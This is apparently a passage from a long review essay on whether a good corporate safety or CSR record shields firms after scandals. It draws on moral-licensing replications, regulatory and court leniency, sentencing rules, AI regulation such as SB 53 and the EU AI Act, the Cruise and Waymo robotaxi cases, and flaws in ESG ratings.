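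Burbano and Chiles's later paper, *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (2021), suggests why results might differ between employers. In the study, messages about ethical, social and environmental values made workers feel that they shared the firm's values, but only if the firm was not also monitoring them. The threat of monitoring made workers feel less trusted. This complicates List's advice to keep licensing in mind and monitor employees, because monitoring might catch some cheats but remove the loyalty that kept other workers honest.

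Surveys of ordinary employees also suggest that CSR does not loosen conduct. Kim and Choi (2021), in *Does a Good Company Reduce the Unhealthy Behavior of Its Members?*, surveyed 368 employees three times and linked CSR to less harmful behaviour at work. They attribute this to employees identifying more with the company. But people who are happy in their jobs may both think better of their employer and behave better, whatever the company does for society.

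### Whether moral licensing replicates

The case for licensing inside companies rests partly on many psychological experiments, but that evidence has become much weaker since Ormiston and Wong used it. A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and others combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants, or about 81 per study, and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. A study would need about 330 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that size. When most studies are this small and journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high.

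Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for publication bias in two ways. One method gave an effect of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other gave 0.18. They think the first may be too low and the second too high.

Attempts to repeat well-known experiments have mostly found weaker effects or none. In 2001, Monin and Miller found that people who had just shown that they were not prejudiced were more willing to express a preference that looked prejudiced. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* that a large project in many laboratories found the effect again, but at 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.87. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) then repeated one of the 2001 experiments with 932 people as a registered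 report, for which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. The effect was close to zero for preferences about ethnicity and ran in the opposite direction for gender.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, picked studies at random from the literature rather than choosing famous ones, and repeated them online with 2.5 times as many participants.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
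|---|---:|---:|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |
| Consistency (good deeds led to more good deeds) | 4% | 20% |

The percentages are based on 25 findings, so licensing appeared in only two replications, one of them borderline. Some of the others may have missed a small effect. If the original studies had about 81 participants each, the replications had about 200 and would detect an effect of 0.18 only about a quarter of the time. But a small licensing effect in all of them would not explain why five found the opposite.

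The evidence for licensing is strongest for dishonesty. Both replications that found it concerned immoral acts, and in one, people under-reported income they had earned on a platform with a social purpose. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 effects from more than 31,000 people and found reliable licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, rather than a lack of good behaviour. This gives some support to List and Momeni, who measured cheating. It also suggests that a company should worry more about staff becoming dishonest than about them becoming less generous.

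Newer research casts doubt on whether licensing works through self-image at all. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, combined 115 experiments and compared their effects, measured in standard deviations, by how much other people could observe the participants.

| Were participants observed? | Effects | People | Average effect | After correcting for publication bias |
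|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | About 0 |
| To some extent | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | About 0 |
| Explicitly | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

If good deeds loosened conduct by making people feel good about themselves, they should do so in private too. If licensing happens only when others are watching, it seems more likely that people take liberties because they expect their reputation to excuse them. That would make licensing much closer to moral hazard than the usual theory suggests. However, the result for observed participants comes from only 546 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.79.

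Licensing also fits poorly with List and Momeni's result, because their transcribers worked online, where Rotella and colleagues found no reliable licensing, and had not done anything good themselves. In *Moral Accounting and Real Effort*, Feess, Sarel and Schilling (2026) compared people who chose a morally questionable option with people who had no choice. Only those who had chosen it tried to make up for it in a later task. If moral accounting depends on one's own choices, an employer's donation should do little to make its staff feel entitled to misbehave. Resentment of the employer may therefore explain the transcribers' cheating better than licensing does.

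None of these studies measured licensing among safety engineers or AI developers. In the experiment closest to a safety decision, participants imagined managing a factory that had agreed to run costly pollution filters 60 percent of the time. In the original study, with 46 participants, those who had first written about their own good qualities chose to run the filters less. Blanken and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, once with 150 students and once with 940 people online, and found no effect either time.

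## How regulators and courts treat companies with a good record

Inspectors and prosecutors usually know more about a company's conduct than its customers do, so a good general reputation should sway them less. But they have a lot of discretion, since inspectors choose which factories to visit and prosecutors choose whether to bring charges and what fine to accept. They can give a company credit for its conduct before an offence, which is reputational insurance. They can also credit it for candour afterwards, for example if the company reports its own offence, but that isn't reputational insurance.

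### Fines for bribing foreign officials

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) studied 131 cases against US companies from 1989 to 2016. The average sanction was $22 million and the median $6.6 million. Nearly all such cases end in a negotiated settlement, and official guidance ties the penalty to the revenue the bribes brought in. The researchers therefore tested whether companies with higher KLD scores than others in their industry paid less relative to that revenue.

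In their model, the two sides settle halfway between what the government would gain if the talks failed and what the company would lose, after legal costs:

settlement = ½ × (government's expected gain + company's expected loss).

Suppose the government would gain $14 million from a trial and the company would lose $18 million, and they settle halfway between, at $16 million. If jurors tend to go easier on an admired company, both figures might fall by $4 million, and the settlement would fall to $12 million. A good reputation can therefore lower a fine even if the prosecutor ignores it. Some companies seem to count on jurors' goodwill. Hong and colleagues cite research by Cohen and Gurun, who found that companies facing a jury trial directed advertising and good works at the area where the jurors were likely to live.

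Well-rated companies paid smaller penalties, but their bribes may have been less serious in ways the revenue figures don't capture. To address this, the researchers used the length of each state's legal code, measured in kilobytes and adjusted for population, as an instrument for company ratings. They reasoned that more state law pushes companies towards responsible conduct, which raises their ratings, but has little influence on employees who pay bribes abroad. Companies based in states with longer codes had better ratings, and their bribes were no smaller.

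Hong and colleagues' estimates imply that a rating one standard deviation higher cut the sanction by about 48 percent, or about $3 million for the median case. They report a larger cut of 65 percent, or $14.3 million, but their estimate of −0.65 refers to the logarithm of the sanction, so the reduction is 1 − *e*^(−0.65). The table converts their other estimates in the same way.

| Method | Estimate | Estimate relative to its standard error | Reduction in the sanction |
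|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple comparison | −0.25 | 2.0 | 22% |
| Simple comparison, controlling for bribery revenue | −0.30 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Legal code as instrument | −0.65 | 3.4 | 48% |
| Instrument, controlling for bribery revenue | −0.44 | 4.3 | 36% |
| Instrument, controlling for other differences between states | −1.14 | 1.8 | 68% |
| Instrument, only states in the original legal data | −0.38 | 1.8 | 32% |

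All six estimates point to leniency, but the degree of leniency is very uncertain. The researchers also had to estimate the bribery revenue in 48 of the 131 cases, mostly from the size of the bribe.

The instrument may not fully separate the effect of good conduct from that of candour. Companies in states with more law seem to have been more likely to report their own bribery. Hong and colleagues treat this as no relationship, but the estimate is 1.7 times its standard error, which is significant at the 10% level. Prosecutors reward self-reporting, so part of the apparent credit for a good record may be for self-reporting instead.

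The study may also miss some leniency because it includes only completed cases. The companies in the sample had slightly lower ratings than companies in general. That could mean responsible companies bribe less or that prosecutors are quicker to drop cases against them, but the sample can't be used to tell which.

The leniency does not seem to have been a reward for better behaviour in the case itself. An earlier version of the research, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), found that responsible companies paid about $2 million less, although they did not differ from other companies in the characteristics of their bribes or in how they cooperated. Hong and Liskovich conclude that prosecutors were probably responding to a halo. A company's good KLD score for charity or pensions, for example, is poor evidence of how serious its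 bribery was.

### Inspections after companies volunteer

Environmental regulators have been more lenient with companies that took steps related to the risk in question. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the voluntary 33/50 programme, under which it asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. About 1,300 of the roughly 10,000 invited companies joined. The EPA said that members would get no relief from normal enforcement.

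Companies that joined a voluntary pollution-reduction programme seem to have received some leniency from regulators. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. By 1995, joining the programme had reduced inspections of a company's facilities by 26 or 37 percent, depending on the statistical model, and the chance of enforcement action by 44 percent. Companies that had faced enforcement action shortly before the programme, and so had more to gain from leniency, were about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

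Members also polluted less. Innes and Sam estimate that joining cut releases by more than 45 percent of members' 1990 level, with at least 70 percent of the reduction coming in 1992. Inspections began to fall in 1993, which may partly reflect this progress. Lower pollution accounts for only about a 6 percent fall in inspections, though, while Innes and Sam attribute a further 37 percent directly to membership. Regulators seem to have rewarded companies mostly for joining, or for something else that members had in common, rather than for the measured cut in pollution.

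Studies also disagree about the cut in releases. Innes and Sam cite one earlier study that put it below 19 percent and another that found no cut after allowing for changes over time. Companies report their own releases to the database that all these studies use. A regulator that inspects members less often has fewer chances to catch a false report, and will find fewer violations even if members commit just as many.

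In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves. Regulators took a self-report as a sign that a company was monitoring itself well, and moved enforcement effort elsewhere. These companies later complied better and improved their environmental performance, so the lighter treatment looks justified.

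Regulators gave credit for candour, but past conduct mattered too. In an earlier version of the paper, Toffel and Short found that facilities with clean compliance records had fewer accidental toxic releases after they committed to self-policing, and that regulators inspected them less. They found no evidence of either change at facilities with worse records. A self-report was therefore informative mainly when a company's earlier conduct made it believable, since a company could confess to minor paperwork faults hoping to keep inspectors away from something worse.

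Leniency matched companies' performance better in these environmental studies than in the bribery cases, probably because the companies earned it through relevant actions. A company that looks for its own pollution violations is likely to find and fix some of them, but a good diversity score does not stop a sales manager in another country from paying a bribe.

### Leniency written into sentencing rules

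Some companies also qualify for lower fines under US law. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a court starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the company's gain from the crime, and any loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The court then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every company.

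An effective compliance and ethics programme reduces a company's score by 3 points. Such a programme is an internal system for preventing and detecting crime, with rules, training, monitoring and managers who are responsible for it. A company that promptly reports its own offence, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility reduces its score by 5 points. If it does everything except report the offence, the reduction is only 2. Obstructing the investigation adds 3 points, and the involvement of senior managers can add up to 5.

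Suppose junior employees of a large company commit a fraud that brings the company $20 million, and that this gain sets the base fine. The table shows the range in which the court would normally set the fine.

| What the company did | Score | Multipliers | Fine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing that changes the score | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $20–40 million |
| Had an effective programme | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $8–16 million |
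| Cooperated and accepted responsibility | 3 | 0.60 to 1.20 | $12–24 million |
| Had an effective programme, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $1–4 million |
| Reported the fraud itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $1–4 million |
| Obstructed the investigation | 8 | 1.60 to 3.20 | $32–64 million |

Reporting an offence lowers the fine more here than having had a good compliance programme. In this example, a company that reports the fraud itself pays the same fine with or without the programme, because the multipliers stop falling at a score of zero. A company also loses credit for its programme if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence to the authorities, and usually if senior managers took part in the offence or deliberately ignored it.

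Ordinary good works, such as charity, do not affect this score. Godfrey compared moral capital to the guidelines' treatment of a company's history, but that history can only add points for similar earlier offences, so a clean record does not lower the score.

The scoring system also leaves out many offences in which safety matters. It covers crimes such as fraud, bribery and price-fixing, but not environmental crimes and usually not food and drug offences, for which judges set fines in other ways. In April, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) published an amendment that raises the amounts in the table of offence levels to account for inflation. The new amounts apply to crimes committed from November 2026, and the amendment does not change the credits.

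Courts have almost never given organisations credit for having a compliance programme. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022) report in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced over 30 years received it. About three times as many received the full credit for reporting themselves, but that was still only 1.5 percent of those the scoring system covered. More than half received the smaller credit for cooperating and accepting responsibility.

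Companies with good compliance programmes probably receive most of their leniency before sentencing, so these figures do not show that the programmes are useless. Since 1999 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors to consider a company's programme when they decide whether to charge it. Companies with good programmes may therefore settle without a conviction and never reach sentencing. The bribery cases fit this explanation, since most ended in agreements to defer or drop prosecution, and in 62 percent the company had reported itself.

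The sentencing figures also do not show that programmes prevent crime. Grilli and colleagues point out that about 90 percent of the sentenced organisations had no programme, and suggest that this may have contributed to their prosecution. But 70 percent had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms often have no formal programme whether or not they break the law. To test whether programmes make a difference, researchers would need to compare these organisations with similar firms that were not prosecuted.

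### Whether the credit rewards paperwork

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, objected that such credit rewards programmes that exist mainly on paper. A company can write a code of conduct, run a training course and open a hotline without changing how its managers behave. Courts and regulators have trouble telling such a programme from a serious one. If they reward both, companies have less to fear from breaking the law, and they spend money on programmes that are only for show. Krawiec also argued that there was little evidence that compliance programmes reduced misconduct.

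A careless company can adopt many of the visible parts of a compliance programme as easily as a careful one, so they are poor evidence of care. The parts it would find harder to adopt, such as punishing a profitable manager or giving compliance staff direct access to the board, are also harder for outsiders to check.

Under guidance that the Department of Justice first issued in 2017, prosecutors no longer take a company's compliance programme at face value but ask whether it is well designed, applied in good faith and effective in practice. The department has also set up a unit that includes former compliance lawyers, according to Grilli and colleagues. Under the sentencing guidelines, repeated misconduct of a similar kind casts doubt on whether the company took reasonable steps.

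This answers part of the objection, because prosecutors with access to internal records can find out whether anyone followed up on hotline calls. But they examine a programme only after it has failed to prevent at least one offence, and they have to decide whether that was bad luck or bad management. They also negotiate in private, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies they spared had better programmes than the ones they charged. The 11 reductions in court are too few to settle the question, particularly since Grilli and colleagues could not say how those programmes had met the requirements.

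The EU's AI Act offers credit in vaguer terms. Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made in the relevant codes of practice. The Commission can impose these fines only from August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use this power.

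Article 101 assigns no points to such commitments and does not specify how much they should lower a fine. It also refers to commitments made rather than results achieved, so it is open to Krawiec's objection. The Commission could meet the objection by crediting only providers that kept their commitments. It could even treat a broken commitment as a reason for a higher fine, since the provider evidently knew what it should have done.

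### When safety claims become evidence

A company's statements about its safety can also create legal risks. After the Texas City refinery explosion, BP repeatedly told investors that it was improving process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Investors who sued after the Deepwater Horizon explosion argued that these statements had misled them. They complained, among other things, that BP had presented its new safety management system as covering its operations in general, although it did not cover leased rigs such as Deepwater Horizon.

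In 2012 a federal court in Houston dismissed many of the claims but let some about specific safety statements proceed. US courts generally hold that no reasonable investor would rely on vague optimism, such as a remark that safety is a top priority. A false statement about which rigs a safety system covers can support a claim because investors can check it against the facts. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by being vague, but this makes its statements less useful to everyone else.

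The investors who had bought shares before the explosion could not sue as a group. An appeals court agreed in 2015 that they had no workable way to calculate their losses together, since some would have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. Investors who had bought during the spill argued that BP had understated how fast the oil was flowing, and BP settled with them for $175 million. It had already agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission $525 million over similar statements. In these proceedings, BP paid more for misleading people about the spill while it was happening than for its earlier claims about safety.

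California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies the same idea to AI. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and must not mislead people about whether they follow it. A statement does not break these rules if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

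A fine of that size would have little effect on a company with billions of dollars in revenue. A finding that it had misled the public about safety could do more damage, because customers and other regulators would learn that its past assurances were unreliable. SB 53 also makes large developers liable for failing to follow their own frameworks. That gives careless developers a reason not to promise too much, which makes an ambitious promise better evidence of care. But it may also lead careful developers to promise less than they intend to do.

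Safety claims affect compensation less under strict liability, because the company owes damages no matter how careful it was. A public commitment to safety can also annoy officials, as when the Pentagon named the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its model.

### Cruise and Waymo

Two driverless car companies provide a recent contrast, as one hid part of an accident and the other has published a lot of safety data. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had presented its cars as safer than human drivers, and in July 2023 it ran full-page newspaper advertisements that called humans "terrible drivers". Research on hypocrisy suggests that criticising others this way was risky.

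On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told journalists about the human driver's part in the collision but did not mention the dragging. In meetings with officials, staff played a video without explaining what it showed. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, connection problems sometimes kept officials from seeing the whole video, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

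Three weeks after the accident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

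These fines were for what Cruise withheld, not for the injury. Someone else's mistake started the accident, so Cruise could have argued convincingly that it was unlucky if it had disclosed everything. The dragging was still a serious software fault, and the state might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been open about it. But by hiding the fault, Cruise gave officials reason to doubt everything else it had told them about safety, including its claims that its cars were safer than human drivers.

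Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes detailed crash data. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Such data are better evidence of care than an advertisement because outsiders can compare them with police and insurance records, and a careless company would have more to lose by publishing them.

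The data did not prevent new restrictions. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

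California treated Waymo more gently than Cruise, but Waymo's record may not be the reason. Its cars had injured nobody in these incidents, and there was no sign that the company had hidden anything. Either difference from Cruise could explain why Waymo lost access only to freeways. The restriction also fits the limits of the safety data. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets. Those miles are good evidence of how the cars behave on city streets, but much weaker evidence of how they handle a closed freeway.

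## Why the effect is hard to measure

Waymo and Cruise differed in too many ways for a comparison to show what a good record is worth. Its value is also hard to determine from studies of hundreds of companies, partly because of how those studies measure a good record.

### Ratings that disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six firms' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two firms' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different firms correlate at 0.99. KLD, which most of the share-price studies used, was one of the two raters that agreed least with the others.

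Differences in measurement caused 56 percent of the disagreement between raters. For example, one rater may judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by lawsuits. Another 38 percent came from scope, as when one rater counts lobbying and another ignores it. Only 6 percent came from the weight that raters gave to each topic, so agreeing on weights would do little to reduce the disagreement.

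Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect among the raters. A rater that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. This makes it harder to tell from studies such as Krüger's, or that of Godfrey and colleagues, which kinds of good conduct protect a company.

Random errors in ratings make a real effect look smaller. Suppose two raters measure the same conduct with independent random errors, and their scores correlate at 0.54. If companies whose conduct is one standard deviation better lose one point less after a scandal, companies whose *rating* is one standard deviation better will lose only √0.54 ≈ 0.73 points less. A researcher will then need almost twice as many scandals to detect the difference. There could therefore be a real benefit behind some of the weak results on share prices. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) think the scores contain a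 signal despite the noise, especially about share returns.

### Ratings that change afterwards

Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, downloaded company scores for 2011 to 2017 from Refinitiv, a large ratings firm, in September 2018 and again in September 2020. Between the two downloads, Refinitiv had changed its method and applied the new one to past years. The median change was a fall of 18 percent in a company's overall score and 44 percent in its environmental score. Only 70 percent of the companies in the top tenth of one download were also in the top tenth of the other.

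In one change, Refinitiv cut the score for a yes-or-no question on which a company had reported nothing from half a point to zero. Suppose one company reports on six of ten questions, all favourably, and another reports on all ten, seven of them favourably. Ignoring Refinitiv's weights, the first company's score falls from 8 to 6 while the second's stays at 7, so their ranking reverses although neither has changed its conduct.

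The rewritten data also tended to show higher environmental and social scores than the original for years in which a company's shares had done well. The original scores did not predict later returns, but in the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher went with returns 0.94 percentage points higher a year.

*Rewriting History II* (2021), an earlier version of the research, found the same problem in the 2020 crash. Companies in the S&P 1500 with high original scores did no better than others, but those with high rewritten scores did clearly better. This is a further reason to doubt that responsible companies held up better in 2020, though it does not refute Albuquerque and colleagues, who used later ratings and a broader sample, and whose results were similar when they used another firm's ratings.

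Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, because investors pay for ratings and prefer ones that seem to predict returns. Their evidence does not establish intent, since an honest change of method could also happen to favour companies that had done well. The old scores kept changing, with 86 percent of them revised over six weeks in early 2021, though only 6 percent of companies had any change in the underlying data. A Refinitiv spokesperson denied that the firm had made unannounced changes, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*.

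### What KLD's ratings predict

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, tested whether KLD's environmental ratings predict conduct. KLD's "concern" ratings summarised a company's past environmental record fairly well, and companies with more concerns later polluted slightly more and broke slightly more rules. Its "strength" ratings did not accurately predict either outcome. The ratings may work better in other areas, since *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity* found that they predicted later performance on diversity and governance.

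Flammer finds weak evidence that environmental strengths protect a company, but this result is hard to interpret because the strengths are a poor indicator of whether a company was clean. Investors may have rewarded companies for looking clean.

Subtracting concerns from strengths, as Lins and colleagues did, loses more information. *The Impact of Corporate Social Performance on Financial Risk and Utility* (Oikonomou, Brooks and Pavelin, 2012) gives the example of Exxon Mobil in 2000. KLD credited the company with strong retirement benefits but recorded major controversies over its workers' health and safety. If the two cancel out, Exxon Mobil gets the same score for its treatment of staff as a company for which KLD recorded neither strengths nor concerns.

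A CSR score that counts controversies partly measures the outcome. Suppose that ten companies behave equally well, but five have a serious scandal that costs shareholders 3 percent and five have a minor one that costs 1 percent. The rater marks down only the first five. A researcher who uses that year's ratings will find that the better-rated companies lost two percentage points less, and may attribute the difference to better conduct. Shiu and Yang ran this risk when they measured short-term CSR by the current year's score.

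Using the previous year's score, as Flammer did, solves only part of the problem. A low score may reflect an earlier scandal, and investors may react more strongly because the company has offended again. This harsher reaction to repeat offenders would look like leniency towards responsible companies.

### Which companies have scandals

Event studies include only companies that have had a negative event, and responsible companies may have fewer events or different ones. Suppose 1,000 careless companies have 50 accidents a year and 1,000 careful companies have 10. Shareholders lose 1 percent after a minor accident and 5 percent after a serious one, whatever the company's record. Careful companies prevent most minor accidents but a smaller share of serious ones.

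| | Minor accidents | Serious accidents | Average loss per accident | Sum of all losses (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careless companies | 40 | 10 | 1.8% | 90 |
| Careful companies | 4 | 6 | 3.4% | 34 |

Investors treated every company alike, and care cut the total loss by more than half. But an event study would show careful companies losing almost twice as much per accident, which a researcher might take as evidence that a good record backfires. The bias can also go the other way. If care mainly makes accidents less serious, careful companies will lose less per accident, and investors will seem lenient toward them even if they are not.

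Drawing cases from newspapers creates another selection problem. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine took the 283 cases in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999) from the index of the Wall Street Journal, which Flammer also used, as did Shiu and Yang. If editors report every small lapse at a famous green company but only the worst at an obscure one, the green company's reported lapses will be milder on average, and its shares will fall less. Official records avoid the editors' choices but depend on where inspectors look, and Innes and Sam found that inspectors visited companies in the 33/50 programme less often.

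### Rich and well-run companies

A company with plenty of money can pay for CSR and also survive a scandal. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of rich and poor companies, and that after a scandal the rich ones lose 2 percent and the poor ones 4 percent, regardless of CSR. If 80 percent of the rich companies but only 20 percent of the poor ones have good CSR ratings, well-rated companies will lose an average of 2.4 percent and the others 3.6 percent. That 1.2-point gap is as large as many published estimates of CSR's protective effect.

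Researchers can control for a company's cash and debt, which appear in its accounts, but the quality of its management is much harder to observe. Oikonomou and colleagues followed S&P 500 companies from 1992 to 2009 and found that those that behaved well tended to have slightly lower financial risk, while those that behaved badly tended to have clearly higher risk. Goodwill could explain this, but they acknowledge that good management could too. A badly run company is likely to have more scandals and a less stable share price.

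Checking whether CSR or lower risk came first helps somewhat. Oikonomou and colleagues cite a review by Orlitzky and Benjamin, in which the link between CSR and later risk was about twice as strong as the link between risk and later CSR. This makes it less likely that companies engage in CSR only because they are already secure. However, good management could still lead to both CSR and lower risk.

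### Separating lost trust from legal costs

Because a fall in the share price also includes legal costs, economists estimate the lost trust by subtraction:

reputational loss = fall in market value − fines and damages − clean-up costs.

Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a toxic spill and its abnormal return is −3 percent, a loss of $600 million. If investors expect $150 million in fines and damages and $350 million in clean-up costs, the reputational loss is $100 million, or 0.5 percent of the company's value. A good record that halved this loss would reduce the fall in the share price only from 3 to 2.75 percent. The estimate is also sensitive to the assumed costs, since the reputational loss would be zero if investors expected the clean-up to cost $450 million.

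Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared US companies' share price losses after environmental violations with their legal penalties. Share prices fell significantly, but the losses were about as large as the penalties. The researchers conclude that the law disciplines polluters more than lost reputation does.

Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the article, reports that the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with data on fines for 148. Where the penalties were known, they averaged 2.26 percent of the company's market value, while the share price fell by an average of 0.62 percent. Taken literally, the penalties more than account for the fall, leaving none of it to attribute to lost reputation. Some cases first reached the newspaper at settlement, when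 investors may already have known about them. Without those cases, lost reputation made up about a fifth of the fall, but this was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational loss on average.

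This is probably because the victims of pollution are often not the polluter's customers. Karpoff and colleagues give the example of an electroplating company that dumps chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they have no purchases to withdraw. The company's customers have no direct reason to leave if the plating is as good as before.

Fraud is different because it harms the people a company deals with. According to *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, lost reputation makes up two-thirds of the fall in value when a company's false accounts come to light, and is more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. In the Tylenol case, where the victims were customers, Mitchell also estimated a large loss beyond the direct costs.

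A good record can therefore prevent much more reputational loss when a company harms customers or investors than when it pollutes a river. If Flammer's result for environmental harm is real, it may reflect an expectation of lower fines more than greater customer loyalty.

Subtracting the legal costs can also hide part of the insurance benefit. Suppose two companies have identical spills and lose the same amount of trust, but regulators fine the admired one $100 million and the other $150 million. After subtracting the fines, a researcher will find equal reputational losses and miss the $50 million that the good record saved. Researchers need to compare the fines separately, as Hong and colleagues did for bribery.

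Incomplete penalty records can make reputational losses look larger than they are. De Amicis and Falconieri note in *Environmental Penalties and Green Talk* that Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties in the US, does not always include the cost of repairs that regulators order. When that cost is missing, anyone who subtracts only the recorded penalty from a firm's total loss will count some of the repair bill as lost reputation.

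### What investors already expected

An abnormal return measures only what surprised investors. Suppose an admired company and an ordinary one have similar factory accidents in March, and the regulator announces their fines in December. In March, investors expect the admired company to pay $100 million and the ordinary one to pay $150 million. If both guesses are right, neither share price moves when the fines are announced. A study of the December returns would find no benefit from a good record, because investors had already accounted for the smaller fine in March.

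Surprise can also make a good record look harmful. De Amicis and Falconieri studied environmental penalties against US companies from 2012 to 2022 and found that share prices fell more when investors had reason to see the company as green. Investors could be punishing hypocrisy, but surprise alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose investors had put the chance of a $100 million fine at 20 percent for a green company and 70 percent for a dirty one. Share prices would already reflect those expected losses, so if both companies were fined, the green company's value would fall by $80 million and the dirty one's by only $30 million.

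Companies may see a penalty coming before investors do. De Amicis and Falconieri found that chief executives talked less about the environment in calls with investors just before a penalty, especially at companies with high environmental ratings.

### Small samples and flexible tests

Because share prices are noisy, small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Suppose a good record saves half a point, and each study estimates this with a standard error of half a point. Only about one study in six will get a significant positive result, which requires an estimate of nearly one point. If journals publish only those studies, the average published estimate will be about 1.25 points, two and a half times the true effect.

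Researchers also have many ways to run the test. The studies of share prices used windows of 2, 7, 11 and 21 days. KLD rates seven areas of conduct, and a researcher can use the strengths, the concerns or the difference between them. These choices alone allow 4 × 7 × 3 = 84 tests. If CSR had no effect, about four of them would be significant at the 5% level on average. A researcher who tries a few versions and sincerely prefers the one that fits the theory will produce the same bias as one who cheats.

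The danger is greatest for findings that apply only to one kind of CSR or one kind of company, because researchers can look for so many of them. It is hard to say how much of the research on reputational insurance this affects.

### A test that would settle most of this

A better test would deal with confounding by starting with something outside a company's control that changed its CSR or the visibility of its CSR. Researchers would then wait for negative events whose severity they could measure independently, such as recalls with a known number of injuries, so that they could compare the events. They would also have to count the events at companies with and without the change, to see whether good conduct had prevented some of them. If they published their choice of window and measure in advance, they could not adjust it to fit the results.

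*Do Firms Care about ESG Ratings?* (2024) uses Refinitiv's change of method as a natural experiment, since companies' scores changed suddenly although their conduct had not. It examines whether companies then changed their reporting and conduct, not what happened to them after later scandals. Investors seem to have noticed the new scores, since *Rewriting History II* found that shares rose at the companies whose scores did best under the new method and fell at those whose scores dropped most. But the new scores also favoured companies whose shares had done well, so the changes in scores were not random.

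Three studies described earlier come closer, because they also observe reactions to a negative event.

| Study | What changed the record or its visibility | How severity was comparable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage and colleagues | Election calendars affected BP's advertising | The same oil spill everywhere | Tests BP's image, not its conduct |
| Hong and colleagues | State legal codes affected CSR ratings | Revenue from the bribes | Companies in those states may also report themselves more |
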